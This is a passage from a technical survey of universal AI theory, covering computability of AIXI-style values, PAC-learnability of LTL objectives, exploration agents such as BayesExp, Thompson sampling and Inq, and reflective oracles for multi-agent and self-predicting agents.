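The second step can fail if finite histories have utilities of their own. For example, let u be 1 if the interaction ends before the first percept and 0 otherwise. The expected utility is then 1 minus the total probability of all first percepts. A program can compute lower bounds that rise to that total, which give upper bounds that fall to the expected utility, but in general it can't compute lower bounds that rise to the expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter's example instead reverses the sign of a set of nonnegative rewards that includes 0, which turns a lower semicomputable value into an upper semicomputable one.

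Such a value is still limit computable if u is continuous and computable on finite histories. The argument is the same as for the recursive value with negative rewards. The table below compares the cases for the best value at the start of the interaction, assuming a lower semicomputable environment and, in the cases with rewards, a computable discount.

| Value | Condition | Level |
|---|---|---|
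| Choquet integral | u nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable | lower semicomputable |
| recursive value | nonnegative rewards that include 0 | lower semicomputable |
| recursive value | some negative rewards | limit computable, not lower semicomputable in general |
| expected utility with separate utilities for finite histories | u continuous and computable | limit computable, not lower semicomputable in general |

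The advantage of the Choquet integral is small in practice. Leike and Hutter's theorem about ε-optimal policies needs only a limit computable value, so lower semicomputability doesn't improve it. Updating on the history involves a division, and the result is often not lower semicomputable, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent can skip the division when it compares policies, because the divisor is the same for all of them. Lower semicomputability does help in proofs that a version of AIXI with bounded computation time converges.

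### Temporal logic and learning from samples

Continuity also matters when an agent has to learn an unknown environment from finitely many samples. Researchers often state such an agent's goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". An LTL goal might be that a pole always stays upright or that a car eventually reaches the top of a hill. The agent maximizes the probability that its infinite history satisfies the formula.

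Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study LTL goals in an MDP with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities, which the agent may reset to its initial state. A goal is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can find an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples bounded in terms of ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable, with a polynomial bound, only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is true. "The light is on for the first two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach h" and "never enter q" do not.

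Their basic example has two possible environments. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions. One action leads to h with probability p, the other leads to q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. It can never leave h or q. The environments differ only in which action leads to h. The best policy eventually reaches h with certainty, but an agent that has never seen a transition out of g can only guess which action to take. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

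$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For δ = 0.1 this is about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no finite number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms and found that they needed more and more samples as p fell.

Discounting removes this problem. With γ = 0.95 and a single reward of 1 for reaching h, the right action is worth only about 0.00002 if p is one in a million, so either action is ε-optimal for ε = 0.01. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the agent soon sees a transition out of g.

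Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) generalize this observation in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. They prove that every continuous objective is PAC-learnable if one counts only samples and ignores computation, and that every computable objective is PAC-learnable by an algorithm. An objective is computable if a program can read an infinite history symbol by symbol and output its utility to any chosen precision. The program reads only finitely many symbols before it answers, so every computable objective is continuous.

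The algorithm finds a horizon H by trying H = 1, 2, 3, and so on. For each H, it runs the objective's program on all histories of length H and checks whether any run needs more than H steps of history. When none does, the algorithm treats every history of up to H steps as a separate state and gives a single reward at step H, equal to the approximate utility. An existing method for finite horizons can then solve the problem. With ten original states, two actions and H = 10, there are about 10^13 histories of full length, but the theorem doesn't require the number of samples to be polynomial.

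Continuity is not necessary here, just as it is not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. Yang and colleagues describe a discontinuous objective that is 0 for the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep growing, and 1 for every other sequence. In a finite MDP, a policy without memory has probability zero of producing that sequence, so every such policy is optimal and the agent has nothing to learn.

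### Learning in the limit

LTL goals are learnable with a finite-sample guarantee if the agent knows more about its environment, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability. The sample bound in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) depends on a recurrence time, roughly how long a finite run must be to match the recurrent behaviour of an infinite one.

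Without such knowledge, an agent can still learn in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves this by translating LTL goals into long-run average rewards that depend on a finite memory of the past. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct method for goals of the form "eventually reach h". At stage k, the algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 2^−k and learns a policy with ε = δ = 2^−k. From some stage onwards, the assumption is correct and ε is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best values of memoryless deterministic policies. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail and the algorithm eventually outputs only optimal policies. The agent can't tell when it has reached that point,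 because this depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The result resembles limit computability, with samples in place of computing time.

### Where the two settings differ

Wyeth and Hutter and Yang and colleagues all use continuity to cut off the future at a finite horizon. But Wyeth and Hutter's theorem requires only that u be lower semicomputable, which doesn't imply continuity, so they have to assume continuity separately. For example, the goal "eventually reach h" is lower semicomputable, because a program can confirm success when it happens, but it is not continuous. In a known environment, a program can approximate the best probability of success from below, but no learner can have a finite-sample guarantee for this goal in every unknown MDP.

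AIXI maximizes expected utility under its own mixture, so an optimal policy can exist without doing well in the true environment. Yang and colleagues guarantee near-optimal behaviour there with high probability, but they assume finitely many states and an agent that can start again. Neither assumption holds for AIXI's environments. If AIXI tries an action that makes its goal permanently unreachable, it learns that the action was bad but can't start again and use that knowledge.

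## Exploration and agents that seek knowledge

AIXI can also do badly in the true environment by never trying the right action. It explores only when it expects exploring to lead to more reward. If an unfamiliar action looks bad enough under its prior, AIXI avoids it, gets no evidence about it and never corrects the mistake. More computing time doesn't help, because exact AIXI has the same problem. Researchers have therefore designed agents that explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent would, and at least one of them is limit computable.

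### The dogmatic prior

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) summarizes an earlier result by Leike and Hutter that a particularly bad prior can make a Bayesian agent follow any policy, however poor, as long as the policy yields some reward. Leike's thesis calls such a prior dogmatic.

One can build a dogmatic prior in much the same way as the mixture that encodes the halting problem. Let π be a computable policy, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

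$$\xi'=0.99\,\nu+0.01\,\xi$$

The mixture of ν and ξ is again universal, and the two keep their relative weights as long as the agent follows π. Deviating from π is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, which has weight 0.01, so it is worth at most 0.01 in the mixture. Following π has the same value in ν and ξ. If π makes a robot stay in a corner for an expected reward of 0.1 per step, the robot stays there forever, even if it could earn 1 per step elsewhere.

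AIXI can stop exploring too early under less contrived priors too. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI eventually acts optimally on average in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter report in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior achieves it, because the agent stops exploring in some environments. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which makes the agent value present rewards more than the later benefits of exploring.

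AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies.

### Asymptotic optimality

A more demanding criterion is that the agent eventually learns to act well in the true environment μ. Let d_t be the difference between the best possible value and the value of the agent's policy after the history before step t:

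$$d_t=V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$$

A policy is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if this difference tends to zero in every one of them. Researchers use three versions of this definition.

| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
| strong | d_t goes to 0 with probability one |
| weak | the average of d_1, …, d_n goes to 0 with probability one as n grows |
| in mean | the expected value of d_t goes to 0 |

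Leike and colleagues give an example with two levers, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. The agent pulls the 0 lever exactly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With γ = 0.95, d_t is at least 0.05 at each of these steps, so the policy is not strongly optimal. It is weakly optimal because the share of steps that are mistakes shrinks toward zero, with only 20 in the first million.

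All three versions compare the agent only with the best it can still achieve. If it falls into a trap where every action yields 0 forever, d_t is 0 from then on and the agent counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because one of them might contain a large reward.

### What Lattimore and Hutter prove

Lattimore and Hutter's first negative result is that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. As in the proof that AIXI is incomputable, for every computable policy π there is a computable environment that gives reward 1 for any action that differs from the one π chooses, and 0 otherwise. In this environment the best possible value is always 1 and π's value is always 0.

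They considered it unlikely that random numbers would help but left the question open. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, say that a simple modification extends the result to stochastic policies. For example, with two actions, the environment can give a reward of 1 for whichever action π is less likely to take, so the policy receives at most about 1/2 per step.

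The second result is that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount is computable. The proof starts from an environment in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With γ = 0.95, the next six steps account for about 26 percent of the remaining discount. Choosing "down" six times in a row therefore lowers the agent's value by about 0.13, so a strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop doing so. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards the sixth consecutive "down" and every later "down" give a reward of 1. An agent following the policy never chooses "down" six times in a row after that point, so it never discovers the difference. Its value stays at or below 0.5, while always choosing "down" has a value of 0.95^5, or about 0.77.

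The third result is that no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal for the discount γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)). At step t, half of the remaining discount lies more than t steps ahead, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. To rule out a reward that comes only after a long run of downs, the agent would repeatedly have to explore from step t to step 2t. This would take up a fixed share of its life, so its average value would never reach the optimum.

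For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy. The agent goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step t, it also starts a burst of log t random actions with probability 1/t, where log is the natural logarithm. Since the sum of 1/t is infinite, the agent starts infinitely many bursts, and they eventually exceed any fixed length. It therefore tries every short plan by chance, although it explores in only about 95 of the first million steps. The policy is incomputable, partly because no algorithm can list all the computable environments and nothing else.

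### Entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents

Random actions are a slow way to discover something that requires a long plan. Orseau and his colleagues proposed agents that plan their exploration and ignore rewards altogether. They use the normalized mixture ξ_norm and look ahead to a finite horizon m. The entropy-seeking agent maximizes its uncertainty about the percepts it will receive:

$$V^\pi_{\text{Ent}}(h)=-\sum_{e_t,\dots,e_m}\xi_{\text{norm}}(e_t\dots e_m\mid h)\,\log_2 \xi_{\text{norm}}(e_t\dots e_m\mid h)$$

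The information-seeking agent maximizes how much it expects to learn about which environment it is in. If w(ν | h) is the weight of ν after the history h, its value is

$$V^\pi_{\text{IG}}(h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\sum_{e_t,\dots,e_m}\nu(e_t\dots e_m\mid h)\,\log_2\frac{\nu(e_t\dots e_m\mid h)}{\xi_{\text{norm}}(e_t\dots e_m\mid h)}$$

For environments that never end, this is the entropy of the mixture's prediction minus the average entropy of the individual environments' predictions. Suppose action β shows the result of a fair coin flip in every environment. Action α shows a fixed bit, which is 0 in environments with a total weight of 0.9 and 1 in the others. The entropy-seeking agent prefers β because it gives 1 bit of entropy, while α gives 0.47. The information-seeking agent prefers α because it gives 0.47 − 0 = 0.47 bits of information, while β gives 1 − 1 = 0.

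Leike and Hutter show why the mixture should be normalized. Their example has two equally likely environments. Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, and that percept identifies the true environment. Action β produces a 0 with probability 0.5 in both environments. Without normalization, the entropy formula gives β a value of 0.5 and α only 0.43, so the agent chooses β even though it gives no information about which environment is true. Normalization changes the values to 1 bit for α and 0 for β.

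### The levels of the knowledge-seeking values

For a finite horizon, Leike and Hutter prove that both optimal values are limit computable. A program can approximate every probability in the formulas, and there are only finitely many percept sequences and policies to consider. Sums, products, logarithms and maxima of converging approximations also converge. The information-seeking value also contains an infinite sum over environments, but each environment contributes at most a constant times its prior weight, and the weights have a finite sum. So ε-optimal knowledge-seeking policies are limit computable, and optimal ones are in Δ3.

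For a discounting agent with an infinite horizon, the bounds rise by one level, to Δ3 for the values and the ε-optimal policies and to Δ4 for the optimal policies. The proof for the recursive value relied on a quantity that only rises as the computation continues. Entropy doesn't have this property, because the term −p log₂ p can fall as the probability p rises, for example from 0.5 at p = 1/2 to about 0.14 at p = 0.9. In a deterministic environment this happens as the agent learns, because its probability for the next percept approaches 1.

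These are upper bounds, and whether they can be lowered depends on how the discount enters the definition. If the discount multiplies the entropy of each step's percept, which can't exceed a fixed number of bits, the value is limit computable by the same argument as for the recursive value with negative rewards.

### BayesExp and its limit-computable version

Lattimore's agent BayesExp combines AIXI with an information-seeking agent. It uses a threshold ε_t that falls towards zero and repeats the following procedure:

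1. At step t, calculate the highest information-seeking value over the next H_t(ε_t) steps, the effective horizon at precision ε_t.
2. If this value exceeds ε_t, follow an optimal information-seeking policy for H_t(ε_t) steps.
3. Otherwise, take one step of an optimal reward-seeking policy for ξ.

BayesExp maximizes reward only when it expects to learn little from any plan within its horizon. The mixture's predictions must then be nearly correct for every such plan, including those the agent has never tried, so the plan that is best under ξ is nearly best in the true environment. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. He also proved that no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal without this condition.

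BayesExp is in Δ3 because it uses exactly optimal policies. Leike and Hutter expect that it is not limit computable, but have not proved it. They replace its policies with limit-computable ones that are 2^−t-optimal at step t for seeking reward and ε_t/2-optimal for seeking information. The error 2^−t goes to zero, so the agent's value on reward-seeking steps still converges to the optimum. An exploration phase starts only if more than ε_t bits are available, so the near-optimal policy's expected information gain is still at least ε_t/2.

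Another tie can occur if the information-seeking value exactly equals the threshold ε_t. A small margin solves this, as it did for near-optimal actions, because either choice is acceptable when the value is close to the threshold.

Leike and Hutter prove that the new agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if ε_t is computable, never increases, and satisfies

$$\varepsilon_t\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{t\,\varepsilon_t}\to 0$$

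The second condition ensures that the share of time spent exploring vanishes as t grows. Suppose the agent can expect to gain at most I bits in total. Each exploration phase up to step t is expected to gain at least ε_t/2 bits, so there are at most about 2I/ε_t phases, each lasting at most about H_t(ε_t) steps. The share of the first t steps spent exploring is therefore at most about 2I · H_t(ε_t)/(tε_t).

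With geometric discounting, the effective horizon is log ε_t / log γ, rounded up. For the threshold ε_t = t^(−1/2), the quotient is therefore about

$$\frac{\ln t}{2\ln(1/\gamma)\,\sqrt t}$$

and it goes to 0 because √t grows faster than ln t. The following values are for γ = 0.95.

| Step t | Threshold ε_t | Horizon H_t(ε_t) | H_t(ε_t)/(tε_t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 10^6 | 0.001 | 135 | 0.135 |
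| 10^8 | 0.0001 | 180 | 0.018 |

A threshold of 1/t falls too fast: tε_t is then always 1, and the quotient grows with the horizon.

Limit computability is the best possible here, because Lattimore and Hutter's first result rules out a computable agent with the same guarantee. For the same reason, no computable rule for stopping the approximation preserves the guarantee.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores without calculating how much there is to learn. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the optimal policy for it for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that this policy is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. Equivalently, for every ε > 0, the probability that the policy's value is more than ε below the optimum goes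 to zero. Unlike BayesExp, Thompson sampling doesn't need a horizon that grows more slowly than t.

Thompson sampling works because the agent repeatedly draws any environment that keeps a substantial weight, follows that environment's optimal policy, and finds out whether the predicted rewards arrive. Eventually, most of the weight is on environments whose optimal policies are nearly optimal in the true environment.

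Convergence in mean allows infinitely many mistakes, and Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling makes them in some environments. In their example, the agent can earn 1/2 per step by staying where it is, or take a detour that is never worth taking in the true environment. For every k, however, the class contains an environment in which the detour is worth taking from step k onwards, and no finite history rules out all of these environments. The agent therefore takes the detour infinitely often, losing at least (γ − γ²)/2 each time, or about 0.024 for γ = 0.95. So Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Whether it is weakly optimal was left open in 2016, although Cohen and colleagues later describe it as weakly optimal.

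The guarantee also doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses by exploring. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.99, one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.95 stays with the first lever and loses 10 in total reward. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one and loses about 500. Leike and colleagues prove that the average loss per step goes to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discount function meets some mild conditions. But with geometric discounting, the recovery condition is very strong, because the agent has to be able to recover faster and faster.

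### Strong optimality through random exploration

The proof that strong optimality is impossible applies only to deterministic policies, which must stop exploring at some definite step. A stochastic policy can explore with probability 1/t at step t, so it explores less and less often but never stops. Inq, an agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, has a stochastic policy and is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if its effective horizon is bounded, as it is with geometric discounting.

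For every length m, Inq considers expeditions, which are m-step plans that maximize expected information gain. At each step, it follows a given expedition with a probability proportional to the expected gain, up to 1/(m²(m+1)). Otherwise it maximizes reward. It decides at every step whether to continue, so it rarely completes a long expedition, but it always has some chance of doing so while there is something to learn.

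The proof needs a prior with finite entropy, so Inq weights environments by 2^(−cK), with c slightly above 1, instead of 2^(−K). The total amount to learn is then finite, and the probability of exploring goes to zero. This can happen only if the agent no longer learns anything from even the most informative plans of each length, in which case it correctly predicts the results of all plans within its horizon. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that strong optimality is impossible for an agent whose horizon grows without bound.

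Inq is incomputable, but becomes computable if the class of environments is finite. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version that plans six steps ahead in grid-worlds with a single source of reward. On a 20 × 20 grid it did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling. They think Thompson sampling did worse because the agent moves at random whenever the environment it has drawn places the reward beyond its planning horizon.

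## Agents that must predict other agents or themselves

AIXI also has trouble learning when its environment contains a second AIXI. Suppose an environment shows the agent another AIXI's moves. The history determines these moves, so the environment is a measure, and the only measures in AIXI's mixture are computable ones. AIXI's policy is not computable, so neither agent's hypotheses include the other, and the convergence theorems don't guarantee that either learns to predict the other. Giving both agents a halting oracle doesn't help, because they could then consider environments that need such an oracle, but their own policies would again be too complex for the new mixture.

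### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists met this problem first. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing policy. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game end up close to an ε-Nash equilibrium if each gives positive prior probability to the policies the others actually follow. This condition is called a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over that class.

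Leike illustrates the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. At each step, a player receives the following reward.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3/4 | 0 |
| Player defects | 1 | 1/4 |

For every t, the class contains a policy g_t that cooperates until step t and defects from then on, but if the other player defects earlier, it starts defecting then and never stops. The class also contains g_∞, which never defects first. Suppose γ = 0.95 and a player believes that the other follows g_10 or g_∞. Defecting from step 9 on is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.29. Cooperating until the other defects is worth 0.75 against g_∞ and about 0.26 against g_10. The player should defect at step 9 only if it is more than about 95 percent sure of g_10. Its best policy is g_9 in that case and g_∞ otherwise, and both are in the class.

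Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, breaks this property. Suppose a player defected two steps ago and both players defected in the last step. Every policy in the enlarged class defects again. The player could instead cooperate for two steps and return to defecting if the other player doesn't respond. This policy is worth 0.71 against tit-for-tat and 0.23 against the other policies, compared with about 0.25 for defecting forever. If the player gives tit-for-tat a probability above about 5 percent, its best policy is to offer cooperation, and no policy in the class does that.

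Wyeth and colleagues point out that if we took the class of all programs and let each player simulate the other, player 1 would simulate player 2 simulating player 1, and so on without end.

### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015, which avoid this regress. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" T outputs 0 or 1, can flip coins, and can query the same oracle, including about itself.

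For each T and x, the oracle has a threshold q. It answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q. If p equals q, it may answer at random, saying yes with any probability. If T always halts, q must be the exact probability that T outputs 1. If T may run forever, more than one value of q is allowed. For example, if T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, q can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5. The choice of q divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, which turns a semimeasure into a measure.

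A program can find q by binary search, asking the oracle first about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions determine q to within 1/1024. A program with the oracle can therefore compute the completed probabilities to any chosen precision.

The oracle can avoid a contradiction because it is free to randomize. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

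- If 1 − a were greater than 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes. Then a would be 1 and the machine would never output 1.
- If 1 − a were less than 0.3, the oracle would have to answer no. Then a would be 0 and the machine would always output 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so 1 − a must be exactly 0.3. The oracle therefore answers yes with probability 0.7, which the definition allows because p equals q. The standard example uses 1/2 in place of 0.3, so the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2.

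### A program that converges to a reflective oracle

The original proof that reflective oracles exist uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no method for constructing one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm puts all possible questions in a list and searches for consistent answers:

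1. At stage k, consider tables that give a probability of answering yes for each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 2^−k.
2. To check a table, run the machines in these questions for k steps, using the table to answer their questions. Stop a machine if it asks about anything later in the list. The results are lower bounds on the machines' output probabilities. Reject the table if these bounds contradict one of its answers.
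3. If the table passes, extend it to k + 1 questions, changing each earlier answer by at most 2^−(k+1). If no extension passes, go back and try another table.

A reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers gives a table that passes at every stage, so the search always has a table left to try. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search returns to it only finitely often. The table at each stage therefore eventually stops changing, and the tables' answers converge to those of a reflective oracle.

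One can't use the oracle's answers to solve the halting problem, even though they concern machines that might never halt. Suppose a machine runs some program and outputs 1 if the program halts. If the program halts, the oracle answers yes for p = 1/2. If it never halts, the machine has no output, so q can be anything and the oracle may also answer yes. Leike and colleagues prove that no single method of querying solves the halting problem for every reflective oracle.

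### A Bayesian agent within its own class

The environments that a machine with a fixed reflective oracle can generate, completed by the oracle where necessary, form a class that includes every computable measure. Leike and colleagues show that this class also contains a Bayesian mixture that dominates it. Without the oracle, a mixture of environments with lower semicomputable conditionals is not in its own class, because its conditionals are quotients, which need not be lower semicomputable. With the oracle, the machine that generates the mixture can look up its own completed probability for the history and use it as the denominator. The quotient can then be approximated from below, so the machine can generate the next percept with at least these probabilities, and the oracle supplies any missing probability.

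The oracle also removes the difficulty with ties. It makes the values of the two actions α and β computable to any precision, so there is a machine that outputs 1 after history h with probability

$$\frac{V^*(h\alpha)-V^*(h\beta)+1}{2}$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and takes α if the answer is yes and β if it is no. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle must answer yes. If both are worth 0.7, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are then optimal.

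The resulting policy is exactly optimal for the mixture, and it is limit computable if the oracle is. This improves on the best known upper bound for an exactly optimal AIXI policy, which is Δ3. However, a machine with the oracle typically can't compute the deterministic optimal policies that exist, so the policy may have to randomize. The class also leaves out some of the lower semicomputable environments in AIXI's mixture.

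An environment that contains other agents of this kind is in the class too. Leike and colleagues show that if all players know the game and one another's policies, every computable game has a limit computable Nash equilibrium in which each player acts optimally even after histories that never occur. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, α or β. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If player 2 showed α with probability 0.6, player 1 would always show α, and player 2 would then always show β. The only consistent solution is for both players to show each side with probability 0.5 at every step. The oracle produces this behaviour by answering randomly at exact ties.

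### Learning to play an equilibrium

Players who don't know one another's policies have to learn them. Leike and colleagues concluded in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies directly to Bayesian players with a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three earlier authors, write that the 2016 paper didn't construct the required class of policies or prove this claim. They do both, and show that the players need not know that the others are Bayesian. In a known, computable, infinitely repeated game where everyone sees all actions, the players eventually behave almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium. They eventually randomize where the equilibrium requires it, although a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response.

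This can fail if the players don't know the game. Suppose player 1 repeats ααβ in matching pennies and player 2 always plays α, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing its policy, but a dogmatic prior can make each expect a reward of 0 forever after any deviation. Both players have a grain of truth and are Bayes-optimal, yet they never approach an equilibrium.

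Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use it over the oracle's class, then for every ε > 0 the probability that each is playing an ε-best response goes to one. The theorem holds in every computable game, and the players don't need to know at first that other players exist. The policies are limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior's weights to sum to one and to be computable with the oracle to any precision. If the weights sum to less than one, as the weights 2^−K do, a draw may return no environment and leave the agent stuck.

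In matching pennies, two Thompson samplers each end up with a value close to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, they may end up defecting forever, because that is also an equilibrium. Leike notes that the outcome depends on the priors and chance. The players also don't generally learn to respond well after histories they never see.

### Two impossibility theorems

Economists had earlier proved results that seemed to rule out a solution. John Nachbar showed that, for a broad range of repeated games, no class of policies meets all four of these conditions: players learn to predict one another, the class is closed under simple changes such as renaming actions, every player has an ε-best response in the class, and the class satisfies purity. Purity requires every random policy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions that the random policy takes with more than some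 fixed probability.

The class built from a reflective oracle doesn't meet the purity condition. It contains a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle for what the tth machine in a list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is somewhere in the list. If one is at position 50, the new policy is certain to act differently from it at step 50, so the new policy has no deterministic counterpart. The diagonal argument that ruled out computable universal predictors helps make a solution possible here.

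Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered games in which a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, changes each payoff. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same value, which has probability zero after such a change. The players therefore act deterministically and either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and gives each member positive weight, so it can't include payoffs changed by arbitrary real numbers. Within the class, the oracle can complete machines that don't halt in different ways, and this affects the values enough to make exact ties possible. The reply is valid, but it means the convergence theorem doesn't cover the games Foster and Young had in mind.

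### Self-AIXI

An agent may also have to predict itself. AIXI plans by searching for the best action at every future step. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023, called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it as a learning-based approximation to AIXI that avoids exhaustive search. Self-AIXI keeps a mixture of policies, ζ, and updates their weights according to how well each predicted its past actions. It then chooses

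$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha)$$

where the value assumes that the agent takes action a now and that ζ chooses all later actions. The only maximization is over the current action. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning systems that train a model on the results of an expensive search and use it to guide later searches.

How well Self-AIXI chooses depends on its self-model ζ. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 0.6 per step or enter a room with two doors. One door leads to a reward of 1 per step and the other to 0, and the agent knows which is which. AIXI enters, because it plans to take the better door. If ζ assigns probability 1/2 to the agent taking each door, Self-AIXI values the room at about 0.5 and stays outside. It would take the better door if it were in the room, but since it never enters, it gets no evidence to correct ζ.

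Catt and colleagues gave conditions under which Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's performance. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class that ζ mixes, but they didn't construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues construct one with a reflective oracle. ζ then gives positive weight to the policy the agent follows, so the agent's beliefs about itself can be consistent, and both ζ and the policy are limit computable if the oracle is. This doesn't solve the problem with the room. Another of Catt and colleagues' conditions concerns behaviour after histories that the agent's policy doesn't produce, and Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it to hold for any pair of policy and environment classes.

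*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes removing the unjustified assumptions by adding ε-greedy exploration, taking a random action with a small fixed probability. The agent would then sometimes enter the room and learn which door it takes. The paper argues that this version is asymptotically ε-optimal, using a proof close to the one for its own agent, AIQI, which also predicts the values of its actions. The exploration never stops, so it keeps slightly reducing the agent's performance.

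### Agents that are part of the world they predict

Self-AIXI models itself and its environment separately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two models into one. Its agents assign probabilities to whole universes that include themselves, and predict their own actions and percepts together. An agent's action can then be evidence about its environment, including what a similar agent will choose.

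This matters in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. With the payoffs above, defecting gives 1/4 more than cooperating whatever the copy does, so an agent that considers only the causal effects of its action defects. An embedded agent instead evaluates each action by the payoff it would expect on learning that it had taken that action. If it believes that the copy makes the same choice with probability s, its expected payoff is 0.75s for cooperating and 1 − 0.75s for defecting, so it cooperates if s exceeds 2/3.

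A prior that favours short programs supports such beliefs, because similar agents can share a description. If two agents run the same 1,000-bit program, a description of a universe containing both needs to include the program only once, whereas two unrelated programs of that length would take about 1,000 bits more. The paper proves that the Solomonoff prior always produces some correlation between the agent's policy and its environment.

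If these agents have a grain of truth, they converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds nearly optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. This requires less than Nash equilibrium in one respect, since an agent's beliefs about actions it never tries may be wrong. The paper uses reflective oracles to obtain the grain of truth for a class that includes all computable universes. If such an oracle is limit computable, so is any prediction that a program can compute to any precision with it. With a suitable oracle, the embedded agent's predictions would therefore be limit computable, like those of the reflective Bayesian agent.

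### The choice of oracle and the speed of convergence

Reflective oracles can differ in how they complete machines that don't halt. A machine that never halts can be completed in any way, so for every probability measure, however incomputable, some reflective oracle makes it computable. Therefore, not all reflective oracles are limit computable. Measures that an ordinary program can compute are computable with every reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any others are.

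All players must also use the same oracle, because a policy computed with one oracle may be outside the class built from another. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real people. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent's beliefs about itself and its environment, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

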